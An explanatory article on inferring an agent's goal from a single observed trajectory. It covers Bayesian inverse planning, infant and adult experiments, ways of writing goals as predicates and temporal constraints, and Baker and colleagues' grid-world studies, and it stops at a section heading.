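# Inferring an agent's goal from a single observed trajectory

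## What the observer sees and what it must work out

Goal inference means working out from an agent's actions what it was trying to achieve. People do this routinely and with little effort. Psychologists have tested how early in life the ability appears, and computer scientists have written programs that attempt the same thing. In the most basic version, the observer sees one performance from start to finish, only once and with no explanation.

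A woman in a kitchen moves a bowl from a shelf to the counter, takes the plate that was behind it, puts the plate on the table and stops. From these actions, the observer must work out what she wanted.

Most people would answer that she wanted a plate on the table and that the bowl was in her way. That is probably right, but other explanations fit the same events. She may also have wanted the bowl on the counter so that she could mix something in it. Or she may have wanted the shelf empty so that she could dust it, and the table was a handy place for the plate.

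### The problem stated exactly

A *state* describes the world at one moment in enough detail for the task. An *action* is something the agent does that turns one state into the next. A *predicate* is a statement about objects that is true or false in a state. For example, ON(plate, table) is true when the plate is on the table. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions, and it is all the observer sees. A trajectory used as evidence of a goal is a *demonstration*, even if the agent did not intend to demonstrate anything.

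The kitchen trajectory has four states, with three actions between them:

| State | Action that led to it | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | (start) | ON(bowl, shelf), ON(plate, shelf), BEHIND(plate, bowl) |
| s1 | a1: move the bowl to the counter | ON(bowl, counter), ON(plate, shelf) |
| s2 | a2: take the plate | ON(bowl, counter), HOLDING(woman, plate) |
| s3 | a3: put the plate on the table | ON(bowl, counter), ON(plate, table) |

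A *goal* here is a set of predicates that the agent wants to be true at the end. The goal could be ON(plate, table) alone, or ON(plate, table) together with ON(bowl, counter). Both hold in the final state, s3, so the observer cannot tell from that state alone which goal the agent had.

The observer is given the states s0 to sT, the actions a1 to aT and a set of candidate goals, and must find the probability of each goal. (In the kitchen example, T is 3.) It needs probabilities rather than a single best guess because the evidence may leave two candidates almost equally likely, and an observer that plans to act on its conclusion should know that.

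An agent's actions alone do little to settle what its goal is. In an example from Csibra and Gergely's *'Obsessed with goals'* (2007), a friend pours water from a bottle into a cup. The friend may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, cool the cup, measure the water or have a drink a moment later, and the pouring itself may not show which. Csibra and Gergely class this as an inverse problem, in which the observer must infer the cause of an effect that many causes could have produced. Vision poses the same kind of problem, since endlessly many arrangements of objects cast the same image on the retina. The visual system relies on assumptions to choose between them, for instance that light comes from above. When that assumption is false, as under a lamp on the floor, a viewer can mistake a hollow for a bump. Goal inference also relies on assumptions, and it can go wrong in the same way when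 they are false.

### Bayes' rule, with two goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, put the problem into the language of probability. The observer starts with a *prior*, the probability of each goal before watching. It then needs a *likelihood*, which is how probable the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal. Bayes' rule combines them into a *posterior*, the probability of the goal after watching. In words, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. In symbols, with g for a goal:

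P(g | trajectory) = P(trajectory | g) × P(g) ÷ [the sum of P(trajectory | g′) × P(g′) over every candidate g′]

The division only makes the posteriors add up to 1. The likelihood of a whole trajectory is a product with one factor per action, P(a1 | s0, g) × P(a2 | s1, g) and so on, because the agent picks each action in the state it has reached. The full likelihood also includes a factor for how the world responds to each action. That response doesn't depend on the goal (a wet plate is equally likely to slip whatever its carrier wants), so the factor is the same for every goal and cancels in the division.

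Suppose the observer considers just two goals, the plate on the table and the bowl on the counter. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Action | If she wants the plate on the table | If she wants the bowl on the counter |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the bowl to the counter | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Takes the plate | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Puts the plate on the table | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.729 | 0.009 |

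If the woman wanted only the bowl on the counter, she achieved her goal after one action and had little reason to continue, which is why the table uses 0.05. Once she is holding a plate, she has to put it somewhere, which explains the 0.2. The table leaves out stopping at the end because it is equally likely under either goal.

If each goal has a prior of 0.5, the posterior for the plate is 0.729 ÷ (0.729 + 0.009), or about 0.99. Now suppose the observer knows that she bakes every Sunday and that today is Sunday, so it gives the bowl a prior of 0.9. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.1 × 0.729 = 0.0729 for the plate and 0.9 × 0.009 = 0.0081 for the bowl, so the posterior for the plate is still 0.9. The likelihood ratio is 81 to 1 in favour of the plate, which turns odds of nine to one against it into nine to one in favour. After the first action alone, the likelihoods are equal,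 so the posterior is the same as the prior.

The calculation gives such a clear result because the two goals call for different actions after the first step. All three actions also make sense for a woman who wanted both the bowl on the counter and the plate on the table. To distinguish that goal from wanting only the plate on the table, the observer has to consider what each action was for.

In a real application, the observer needs a way to compute the likelihoods. Baker and colleagues used a model of an agent that usually, though not always, takes the most efficient route to its goal. Such a model assumes that the agent is pursuing its goal without trying to communicate it to anyone watching. In *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) give the example of a baby with candy and a cupcake within reach. If the baby heads south, a viewer concludes that it probably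 wants the candy, though the cupcake remains possible. An actor playing a baby who wants the cupcake might head west, a poor route, purely to make the goal obvious. An observer who mistook the actor for an ordinary baby would use the wrong likelihoods.

### Why the goal is a theory and not an observation

A complete record of where every object in the kitchen was at each moment would not include the woman's goal. The observer infers a goal because it makes sense of what she did. Premack and Woodruff (1978) named the general ability *theory of mind*, which an individual has if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly and because attributing them yields predictions about behaviour. They thought purpose was the mental state people attribute most often.

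Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched videotapes of a human actor struggling to reach bananas that hung overhead or lay outside a cage. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three errors were on one problem, in which the actor had to take cement blocks out of a box before moving it.

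Premack and Woodruff could rule out that Sarah was matching objects in the photograph to objects on the tape, since every tape contained all of them. They could not rule out, from this experiment alone, that she was completing a sequence familiar from her own life. Similarly, any observer that gives the right answer in a familiar scene may only have recognised a routine, without working out a goal.

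Inferring a goal is different from describing an action or copying it. "She is carrying a plate" describes an action but leaves out the goal, which could be to clear the table after dinner. Someone copying her must also decide which parts of the performance to copy. In Csibra and Gergely's example, a friend making coffee leans forward, hums a tune and smiles at the smell of the beans, but a learner who wants coffee doesn't need to copy any of these.

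Infants seem to make choices of this sort. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) describes a study in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. When the adult's hands were free, most infants later used their own heads. When she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders with both hands, only a minority did. She moved her head the same way in both cases, but she had a reason to use it only when her hands were occupied. The infants who switched on the light with their hands had apparently understood that as her goal.

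Prediction is more closely related to goal inference, but it is a further step. Baker and colleagues predict an agent's next action by working out what an agent with each candidate goal would do, then averaging the results, weighted by the posterior probability of each goal. An observer could also predict from a memorised routine, and the difference is easiest to see when the scene changes. Suppose the next morning the plate is at the front of the shelf and the bowl is well off to one side. An observer who has memorised the routine expects the woman to move the bowl first, while one who has inferred that she wants a plate on the table expects her to leave the bowl alone.

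### The expectation of efficiency

That second forecast assumes that people do not do more work than their goal requires. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the best-known philosophical form of this assumption. It describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. The physical stance uses its physical make-up, and the design stance uses what its maker designed it to do. Someone who has no idea what is inside an alarm clock can still predict it from the design stance. When neither stance is practical, one can take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett applies this to people, clams and chess computers. From the intentional stance, one predicts that the computer will not take your knight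 because it knows it would lose a rook by doing so.

Although nobody is perfectly rational, Dennett advises assuming perfect rationality at first and revising downward as the case demands. Baker and colleagues similarly let their model agent err occasionally. They also describe their method as the principle of rationality run in reverse. Dennett reasons forward from beliefs and desires to behaviour, while the observer in the kitchen sees the behaviour and must infer the beliefs and desires that led to it.

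Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, argue that children first use a simpler stance, the *teleological stance*. It explains an action by relating it to a goal state and the physical constraints of the scene, without attributing a desire to the agent. For example, "to get to the other side" explains why the chicken crossed the road by the state the crossing leads to, whereas "it wanted to be on the other side" adds a desire inside the chicken. A goal state explains an action only if the action is the most justifiable way of reaching it under those constraints. If the goal is a plate on the table, moving the bowl passes this test when the bowl is in front of the plate but fails when it is off to one side.

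The two stances lead to the same answer as long as the agent's beliefs are true. But if the woman moves the bowl and finds no plate behind it, nothing in the actual kitchen justifies her action. An observer taking the intentional stance can still explain it by attributing a false belief to her, while one taking the teleological stance cannot. Much of the formal work on goal inference avoids this complication. Baker and colleagues, for example, assume that the agent knows its surroundings completely.

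### Experiments with infants

The evidence that these expectations appear early comes largely from how long infants look at events. An infant who has seen the same event many times grows bored, and then looks longer at a new event if it differs in a way that matters to the infant.

In a 1998 experiment, Woodward showed infants a hand reaching repeatedly for one of two toys, then swapped the toys' positions. Infants of six and nine months looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the original toy, which suggests that they had connected the reach with the toy rather than its location. Csibra cautions that this shows that infants connect the hand with the object it grasps, but not that they think the hand moved *in order to* get the object.

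Woodward's display is also ambiguous, because the hand always goes to the same toy, in the same place, along the same path. Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, showed a version of it to twenty 3-month-olds, who looked for 22.00 seconds at the reach for the new toy and 22.02 seconds at the reach to the new place. Other infants of that age saw an actor reach for one object wherever it was, or reach to one place whatever object was there, and they inferred the goal that the evidence favoured. Woo and colleagues conclude that older infants have a prior expectation that reaches are for objects, and that younger infants have not yet acquired it. In Bayesian terms, the reaches in Woodward's display are equally likely under either goal, so the inference depends on the prior.

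In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), György Gergely and colleagues tested whether infants expect an agent to act efficiently. Infants watched a small circle approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. The infants looked longer when the circle made the same jump, which was now unnecessary, than when it took a straight path it had not taken before. Other infants had first watched the jump with the rectangle off to the side, where it blocked nothing, and they did not look longer at the jump. According to Csibra, the effect also holds at nine months.

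The idea that infants expect agents to minimize cost fits the evidence better than the simpler idea that they know only that things go straight when nothing is in the way. *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) tested the simpler idea by keeping a barrier in place throughout. After watching an agent jump high over a series of tall barriers, twenty 6-month-olds saw it clear a very low barrier with either a familiar high leap or a new low one. Neither path was straight, yet the infants looked at the high leap for 16.24 seconds on average and at the low one for 11.35, which suggests they expected the low one. Infants had the same expectation of an agent whose earlier jumps had cleared nothing, so they cannot simply have been assuming that an efficient agent would stay efficient.

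An eye-tracking study published in 2012 suggested that, before an action ends, 11-month-olds look ahead to the object a hand grasped earlier, even after that object has changed places. *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (2019) repeated the work in several laboratories and found that infants instead anticipated the hand's familiar path. This counts against the idea that infants of that age use goals to follow an action as it unfolds, but it does not overturn Woodward's result, which rests on a different measure.

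Woodward and Sommerville's 2000 study, which Csibra also describes, is the infant study closest to the kitchen example, because a lid over a toy presents an observer with the same problem as a bowl in front of a plate. A hand opened one of two transparent boxes and took out the toy inside. After the experimenters swapped the toys, 12-month-olds looked longer when the hand touched the same box as before than when it touched the box that now held the original toy. If the toys had been in front of the boxes from the start, so that opening a box achieved nothing, the infants did not expect the hand to follow the toy. Younger infants do not make this inference, according to *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (2023), although they can infer the goal of a direct reach from about five months.

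## Goals stated as conditions on the final state

In the kitchen example, the woman's goal was a single predicate, ON(plate, table). Most household goals need more than one, and often several objects of the same kind. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch-And-Help*, describe a test in which a program watches someone do a chore in a simulated home and then helps with the same chore in another home. They write the goal as a list of predicates with counts, for example:

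ON(plate, dinnertable):2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable):1

This means that the agent wants two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table at the end.

### What the notation means

The list is a *conjunction*, which means every item on it has to be true, so two plates without a wine glass do not meet the goal.

The words "plate" and "wineglass" name classes of object, so any two plates will do, but whoever carries out the goal still has to pick particular ones. In an example from Puig and colleagues, a home contains two plates, numbered 12 and 52, and a dinner table, numbered 31. The planner, a program that finds a sequence of actions leading to a goal, replaces the general predicate with ON(12, 31) and ON(52, 31). An observer has to infer what the agent wanted from the two particular plates she used. If the notation has only classes, the observer cannot conclude that she wanted her grandmother's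 plates. If she walks past a stack of plates beside the table to fetch two from the attic, the observer has to treat the detour as a mistake.

A count in a goal can mean "at least" or "exactly". A third plate on the table is compatible with a goal of at least two plates, but not with a goal of exactly two.

In the "at least" version, let n(p, s) be the number of objects for which predicate p is true in state s, and let c(p) be the count in the goal. State s meets the goal if n(p, s) ≥ c(p) for every predicate p on the list. The goal is therefore a set of acceptable states, usually a large one. Suppose the goal is to have at least two plates and one wine glass on the table, in a house with six plates and four wine glasses. There are 57 ways to choose the plates and 15 ways to choose the glasses, so there are 855 acceptable selections. The position of each object on the table can also vary,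 as can everything else in the house. Adding a predicate to the list can shrink the set but can't enlarge it.

The same goal can be written as a *reward*, a number that scores how well an agent is doing. The reward is 1 in every acceptable state and 0 in every other. Puig and colleagues score their helping program this way but subtract 0.004 for each step, so a program that uses all 250 steps without success scores −1. Without the subtraction, a quick route and a slow one to the same final state would score the same.

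Every final-state goal gives a reward of this kind, but many such rewards don't correspond to any final-state goal. For example, a host may want two plates but be happier with three. A final-state goal can't express that preference because it only classifies states as acceptable or unacceptable. If a host would be content with either a wine glass or a water glass, there is a set of acceptable states, but a plain conjunction can't describe it because it can't express "or".

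### How many goals there are

Puig and colleagues use four predicates for setting a dinner table, one each for plates, forks, water glasses and wine glasses. If an agent may want zero, one or two of each, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, or 80 goals after excluding the one in which it wants nothing.

The full list has thirty predicates. The same calculation gives 3^30 − 1 goals, or about 2 × 10^14, and an observer that checked a million of them every second would need about six and a half years. Background knowledge can shrink this number. The thirty predicates fall into five household activities, such as washing dishes or putting away groceries. An observer that knows the goal belongs to just one activity has only about 11,000 goals to consider.

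The final state also rules out many goals, provided the agent succeeded. Suppose the table ends up with two plates, one fork and one wine glass. The agent may have wanted a minimum of zero, one or two plates, zero or one fork, and zero or one wine glass. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, or 11 goals excluding the empty one. The other 69 of the original 80 goals require more of some item than is on the table.

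Fewer goals fit the table if the counts are read more strictly. If each count means "exactly" and the agent doesn't care about anything the goal leaves out, seven goals fit. If anything the goal leaves out must also be absent, only one fits, but only because this reading assumes that the agent wanted everything on the table, including a fork that someone left there at lunch.

The trajectory is a better guide to her goal. If the woman carried all four objects from a cupboard, then under ten of the eleven goals she brought at least one object she didn't need. An observer that expects her to act efficiently will favour the goal that includes all four.

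### Conditions that were true from the start

That argument fails for the fork from lunch. A woman who wants a fork on the table and a woman who doesn't care will both leave it where it is, so the likelihoods are equal and the observer keeps its prior.

One remedy is to consider only predicates that changed, but people also act to keep things as they are. If the woman takes the long way round the table to avoid a vase, we can infer from her route that she probably wants the vase to stay upright. The remedy would miss that part of her goal because UPRIGHT(vase) was true throughout.

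A condition on the final state alone also cannot express a goal such as "one more plate". Suppose one plate is already on the table and she adds a second. She may have wanted two plates, or she may have wanted one more than before because a guest was coming. Both goals lead to the same actions here, but in a home where the table starts with three plates, the first requires no work and the second requires adding a fourth.

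### Order, and conditions that must hold throughout

Some goals concern what happens along the way, but the goal of washing a plate and then putting it away can be stated as a condition on the final state. If the observer has a predicate for cleanliness, CLEAN(plate) together with IN(plate, cupboard) is enough. The condition doesn't need to specify the order, because people don't wash plates inside cupboards.

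If different orders of actions lead to the same final state, a goal about order has to be stated separately. In *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) recorded six people setting a real dinner table. The rules were to put the large plate down before the small one and the small one before the bowl, and never to let a wrist come too close to a centrepiece. A photograph of the finished table would not show whether anyone had broken these rules. Similarly, if a woman wants to spill nothing but spills some water and wipes it up, the final state would not show the spill.

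Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues (2023), in *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models*, note that existing programs for recognising goals assume a single conjunction about a single final state. They use a logic with terms for time instead:

- "Eventually A" means that A is true in at least one state of the trajectory.
- "Always A" means that A is true in every state.
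- "A until B" means that B becomes true at some point and that A is true in every state before then.

With these terms, "spill nothing" becomes "always not SPILLED". A cook who wants to ring a bell before serving dinner has the goal "not SERVED until RUNG", together with "eventually SERVED".

Rewards can capture some of these goals without any new logic. A penalty for every state with water on the floor counts against a spill even if someone mops it up later. The bell goal is harder to capture, because once the bell stops ringing, the kitchen looks the same whether or not anyone rang it. A reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state is called *Markovian*. According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), earlier work proved that several classes of task each include at least one task that no Markovian reward can express. *On the Expressivity of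 Markov Reward* (2021) attributes such failures to the Markovian restriction and leaves open whether a reward based on history would also require a different description of the state.

For planning, Pereira and colleagues show that a larger state is enough. They turn the goal into an automaton, which reads the trajectory one state at a time and stores only the information it needs. For the bell, its settings are "not yet rung", "rung in time" and "served too early". They add the automaton's current setting to the state and update it after every action. The goal then becomes a condition on the final state, that the automaton be in an acceptable setting. They prove that the new problem has a solution exactly when the original does.

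So the final-state definition can cover order and constraints, as long as the state includes the right facts about the past. But an observer may not know which facts to include. An observer that doesn't record whether the bell was rung will never conclude that ringing it mattered. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) instead leave the state unchanged and infer a yes-or-no reward that can depend on the history.

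### Three building blocks for richer goals

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, developed a robot system that infers a task from one to three demonstrations. They build every goal from three constructors:

- Ach (for "achieve") takes a conjunction of predicates, all of which must become true.
- Seq takes several goals. The trajectory must divide into consecutive segments that meet them in the order given.
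- Constrain takes a condition and a goal. The agent must meet the goal while keeping the condition true throughout.

Because Seq and Constrain accept goals built with any of the three constructors, a short expression can describe quite a complicated task.

| What the agent wants | How to write it |
|---|---|
| A plate and a wine glass on the table | Ach(ON(plate, table), ON(wineglass, table)) |
| To wash a plate and then put it away | Seq(Ach(CLEAN(plate)), Ach(IN(plate, cupboard))) |
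| To bring a full cup to the table without tipping it | Constrain(UPRIGHT(cup), Ach(ON(cup, table))) |

The predicates in these expressions refer to particular objects. To make a goal general, Zandonati and colleagues use a short program that picks out the objects in each new scene. In one task, the robot must put utensils upright in a pot in order of size. When the scene contains a spatula and a brush, the program produces a goal with the spatula first and the brush second. In another kitchen, it would find different utensils and order them by size in the goal.

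A richer language for stating goals gives the observer more goals to choose from, and more of them will fit any one demonstration. For example, when someone sets out eight pieces one at a time, the order fits 28 possible rules of the form "place this piece before that one", one for each pair of pieces.

Shah and colleagues ran into this problem even with 71 demonstrations. One version of their model, with a prior that favoured long chains of ordered steps, produced a rule that the fork had to go down before the spoon. No such rule existed, but people had happened to follow that order in all but four demonstrations. The model's scoring helps explain the error. More demanding goals score higher as long as the demonstrations satisfy them, and one violation cancels the support of about four demonstrations that comply, so the four violations cancelled about 16 of the 67 that complied. Another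 version, with a different prior over orderings, had the true rules among its five most probable answers every time.

Zandonati and colleagues use the example of a mug to illustrate a good reason to favour demanding goals. Suppose the possible goals are to put the mug down, to put it on a coaster, and to put it on the coaster while keeping it upright throughout. A demonstrator who carries the mug upright to the coaster satisfies all three. But if only one in ten reasonable ways of putting down a mug ends on the coaster, and only one in twenty of those keeps it upright, then an agent who merely wanted to put it down would do both about once in 200 times. (The fractions are invented for illustration.) The most demanding goal explains the care she took, which would be a coincidence under either of the others. The same reasoning misleads an observer when the extra regularity is only a habit,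 as it was with the fork and the spoon.

### When the movement is the goal

A dancer may finish where she started, having changed nothing in the room. No ordinary final-state goal explains her dancing well, because any condition true at the end was also true at the beginning, so she could have met it by staying still.

Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, tested whether adults then regard the movement itself as the goal. In their first experiment, 128 people watched a cartoon character called Tim repeatedly jump, slide to one side and back, jump again, and slide to the other side and back. For 26 of them, the scene included coloured balls and boxes, and Tim appeared to be sorting the balls by colour. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. When asked what Tim's intention was, all 26 who saw the balls mentioned sorting. Of the 102 who saw the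 empty space, 50 described the movements themselves, with answers such as "to jump, and then slide". Thirty-three mentioned an outside goal, such as reaching for something out of view, and seven of these also described the movements.

These answers also predicted what people expected next. Of the 43 people who gave only the movement as Tim's goal, 36 expected the left-right pattern to continue. Of the 26 who watched the same animation but inferred only an outside goal, 15 expected this, which is no better than chance. The first group therefore probably wasn't just describing the screen because they had no better answer.

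A second experiment tested whether people give an agent's movements as the answer whenever they are unsure, by asking what Tim was keeping secret. Nobody said his movements were the secret, so people do not seem to do this. The experiment also varied whether the movement looked intentional. Fourteen of 30 people took the movement as Tim's goal when it did, and none of 30 did when a machine pushed him around while he slept.

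In the third experiment, Tim held a star and jumped towards a box with a star on it. When he only moved closer, none of 30 people thought that jumping was the goal. When he also jumped away again, between 33% and 43% did, across versions with two to five sets of jumps. Whether he finished where he had begun or nearer the box made no consistent difference. Jumping seemed more like the goal because his route was a poor way of getting to the box.

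Schachner and Carey explain the results with Bayes' rule. Almost any movement could be someone's goal, so the prior probability of movement goals is divided among a vast number of them, and each has a very low prior. Observers therefore infer a goal outside the movement itself whenever one explains the actions well. If none does, and the actions are clearly intentional, a movement goal is the best remaining explanation.

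This suggests another explanation for why the infants copied an adult by switching on a light with their foreheads. They may have thought that using the head was part of her goal, since her hands were free and she had no other reason to use it. Schachner and Carey propose this kind of explanation for exact imitation in general, though their participants were all adults.

A sequence of places can describe a simple dance, for example with Seq(Ach(AT(Tim, left)), Ach(AT(Tim, right))), but it omits the jumps. An observer would also have to add predicates for the direction the dancer is facing before it could infer that the dancer wanted to spin on the spot.

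### What a record of predicates leaves out

An observer may need more than predicates to infer a goal, even when the goal itself is a simple predicate. In *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 500 animations of two agents, drawn as trapezoids, moving among circles, walls and four coloured squares. The agents differ in size and strength. Each has one of 36 possible goals, such as getting the blue circle to the green square, keeping it away from that square, or reaching the other agent.

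For 100 of the animations, 200 people chose each agent's goal from the list, with 20 people judging each animation. They were right 78% of the time, compared with about 3% for random guessing.

The researchers compared people with several programs. Their own program, SIMPLE, starts with guesses about the agents' goals, relationship and strengths. It simulates how the agents and objects would move under each guess, and gives more probability to guesses whose simulated paths stay close to the real ones. Another program reduces each moment to predicates that record whether things are on a square, touching, attached or close together, then infers which goal best explains how those predicates changed.

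SIMPLE was the most accurate program overall. The probabilities it gave to different goals had a correlation of 0.82 with the distribution of people's answers, compared with less than 0.6 for every other program. When the two agents had separate goals that did not conflict, the predicate program was good at recognising that they were neither friends nor rivals, but it identified the right goal only 35% of the time. SIMPLE was weaker when the agents competed over an object, identifying 59% of goals compared with 76% for people.

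The predicate program has no information about forces, masses or continuous motion. If two agents are attached to the same circle, the predicates are the same whether the agents carry it together or pull it in opposite directions. The predicates also don't include whether an agent is strong enough to push a circle to a square. Ying and colleagues attribute the low score to this missing physics. But the predicates also leave out exact positions, so an agent moving across an empty floor may change no predicate until it gets close to something. That could account for part of the low score in scenes where the agents interacted little, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

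The goals in these animations were predicates or their negations, such as a circle being on a square or not being on it. The result is therefore evidence against using predicates to record what the agent did, but not against using them to state what it wanted. A kitchen record made only of predicates probably loses less information, because picking up a plate and putting it down both change which predicates are true. It would still miss a woman stretching towards a plate on a high shelf and giving up because she could not reach it.

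## Inverse planning in grid worlds

The simplest final-state goals have a single predicate about the agent's location, such as AT(agent, A). Baker and colleagues used goals of this kind to test whether people infer goals in the way Bayes' rule predicts. They showed people a dot moving across a *grid world*, a simulated floor on which an agent moves one square at a time, and asked where it was heading. A grid world is simple enough for a computer to calculate the length of every path and, from that, the path's probability under each goal.

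*Inverse planning* means inferring an agent's goal by working out which goal would make the observed actions a sensible plan. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe introduced the name in 2005 in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, adapting it from a common description of vision as "inverse graphics".

### The agent's planning problem

To infer a goal by running planning backwards, an observer first needs a model of how the agent plans. Baker and colleagues use a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical description of a planning problem. It specifies the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state after each action, and the cost of each action. As with a Markovian reward, these probabilities and costs don't depend on what happened before the current state.

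In their golf example, the state includes the score and the ball's position, an action is a choice of club and shot, and every shot costs 1. A golfer can't be sure where the ball will land, so each shot could lead to many states.

The mazes are simpler because every move succeeds. The agent can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares that isn't blocked by a wall. A move north, south, east or west has a cost of 1, and a diagonal move has a cost of √2 because it is longer. Staying still also has a cost of 1, which gives the agent a reason to keep moving. The costs stop when the agent reaches its goal, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the shortest path.

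The model uses the *expected remaining cost* of each action, which is the cost of the step plus the expected cost of getting from the next square to the goal. Value iteration calculates these costs. It starts with a guess for every square, recalculates each square's cost from those of its neighbours, and repeats this until the numbers stop changing. The computer has to do this separately for each candidate goal, because a square close to A may be far from B.

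### From costs to probabilities

If the observer assumed that the agent always took the cheapest action, one odd step would reduce the probability of a goal to zero. Baker and colleagues instead assume that the agent is approximately rational. Cheap actions are likely and expensive ones are unlikely, according to the *softmax* rule:

P(action | state, goal) = exp(−β × expected remaining cost) ÷ [the sum of the same expression over every available action]

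Here exp(x) means e to the power x, where e is about 2.718. The parameter β determines how rarely the agent errs. If β is 0, the agent is equally likely to take any action. If β is large, it almost always takes the most efficient action.

Suppose the agent is on an open floor and its goal is three squares to the east. The table gives the probability of each first move for three values of β, assuming the agent makes no errors after that.

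| First move | Remaining cost | β = 0.5 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 3.00 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| North-east or south-east (each) | 3.83 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Stay | 4.00 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| North or south (each) | 4.41 | 0.10 | 0.04 | under 0.01 |
| West | 5.00 | 0.08 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| North-west or south-west (each) | 5.83 | 0.05 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

In the full model, the expected cost also accounts for mistakes the agent may make later. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) still uses the softmax rule, applying it to the estimated cost of the best plan after each action.

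### Inferring a goal at a fork

Suppose an agent at a fork can go up or right. Goals A and B are both five steps away, A by the upper branch and B by the right-hand one. Going up costs 1 and leaves four steps to A, so the remaining cost is 5. If the agent wants B, going up costs 1 and leaves six steps, so the remaining cost is 7. For going right, the numbers are the other way round. With β = 1:

P(up | A) = e^−5 ÷ (e^−5 + e^−7) = 0.88

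P(up | B) = e^−7 ÷ (e^−7 + e^−5) = 0.12

Only the difference between the costs matters, so costs of 50 and 52 would give the same probabilities. If the agent goes up and the two goals have equal priors, the posterior for A is 0.88 × 0.5 ÷ (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5), which is 0.88. After a second step with the same costs, it rises to 0.98.

How much the observer learns from a step depends on β. A single step up gives A a posterior of 0.73 if β is 0.5, but 0.98 if β is 2. An observer who thinks a careless agent is careful will therefore be too confident.

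### Explaining a change of direction

Now suppose the agent goes up and then right, with the same costs at each step. If it has had one goal throughout, the evidence from the two steps cancels out and the posterior for each goal is 0.5. But an observer might think the agent had changed its mind. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman walking down a street who stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, have changed her mind about where to go, or have finished an errand, such as posting a letter. They built a model for each explanation, each with a different prior over goals.

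The *fixed-goal* model assumes that the agent is trying to reach the same place throughout the trajectory, so it can explain a detour only as an error.

The *changing-goal* model assumes that, after each action, the agent picks its goal afresh with probability γ. It may pick the same goal again, so with two equally likely goals, its goal changes with probability γ/2. Suppose γ is 0.25. After the step up, the posterior for A is 0.88. The possible change of goal lowers this to 0.75 × 0.88 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.79, before the next step. After the step right, the posterior for B is 0.67.

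The *subgoal* model assumes that, with probability κ, the agent must pass through a particular square before it reaches its final goal. Since almost any square could be the subgoal, each one has a low prior. Without this penalty, an observer could explain any path perfectly by adding subgoals. On a floor of 136 squares with κ = 0.6, each possible subgoal has a prior of about 0.004, compared with 0.4 for no subgoal. A subgoal is therefore the better explanation only if it makes the agent's path more than about 90 times as probable as it would be with no subgoal.

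Baker and colleagues also tested a much simpler rule, the *latest-move heuristic*. It assumes that the agent's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards, and ignores the rest of the path. After the steps up and right, it gives B a probability of 0.88. The heuristic is the changing-goal model with γ = 1. Other researchers had proposed similar rules to explain how people recognise intentional movement. If the heuristic matched people's judgements as well as the other models did, there would be little reason to think that people weigh whole paths.

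### The experiments

All participants came from MIT's subject pool. Baker and colleagues compared their average ratings with each model's predictions using a correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relationship. A model with more adjustable parameters can fit any set of ratings better, so the researchers repeatedly fitted each model to a random sample of the ratings and tested it on the rest. The correlations in the table are averages over these tests, and the parameters are those that best fitted the full set of ratings.

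| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What participants judged | The agent's current goal | Its goal at an earlier moment | Its next path |
| Participants | 16 | 16 | 23 |
| Grid | 17 × 9 | 17 × 9 | 17 × 8 |
| Stimuli | 99 | 95 | 8 conditions of 4 trials |
| Fixed-goal model | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing-goal model | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal model | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
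| Latest-move heuristic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| Parameters of the best model | β = 2, γ = 0.25 | β = 0.5, γ = 0.65 | β = 5, κ = 0.6 |

In Experiment 1, the experimenters told participants that each animation showed an intelligent alien moving towards a goal. The letters A, B and C marked the possible goals. A and B were always in the upper and lower right corners, and C was in one of four places. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, and in some animations it had a gap. Each animation paused before the alien arrived, with a line showing its path so far. Participants chose the most likely goal and rated the other two relative to it on a nine-point scale. Baker and colleagues scaled the ratings to add up to 1 to compare them with posteriors.

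### The gap in the wall

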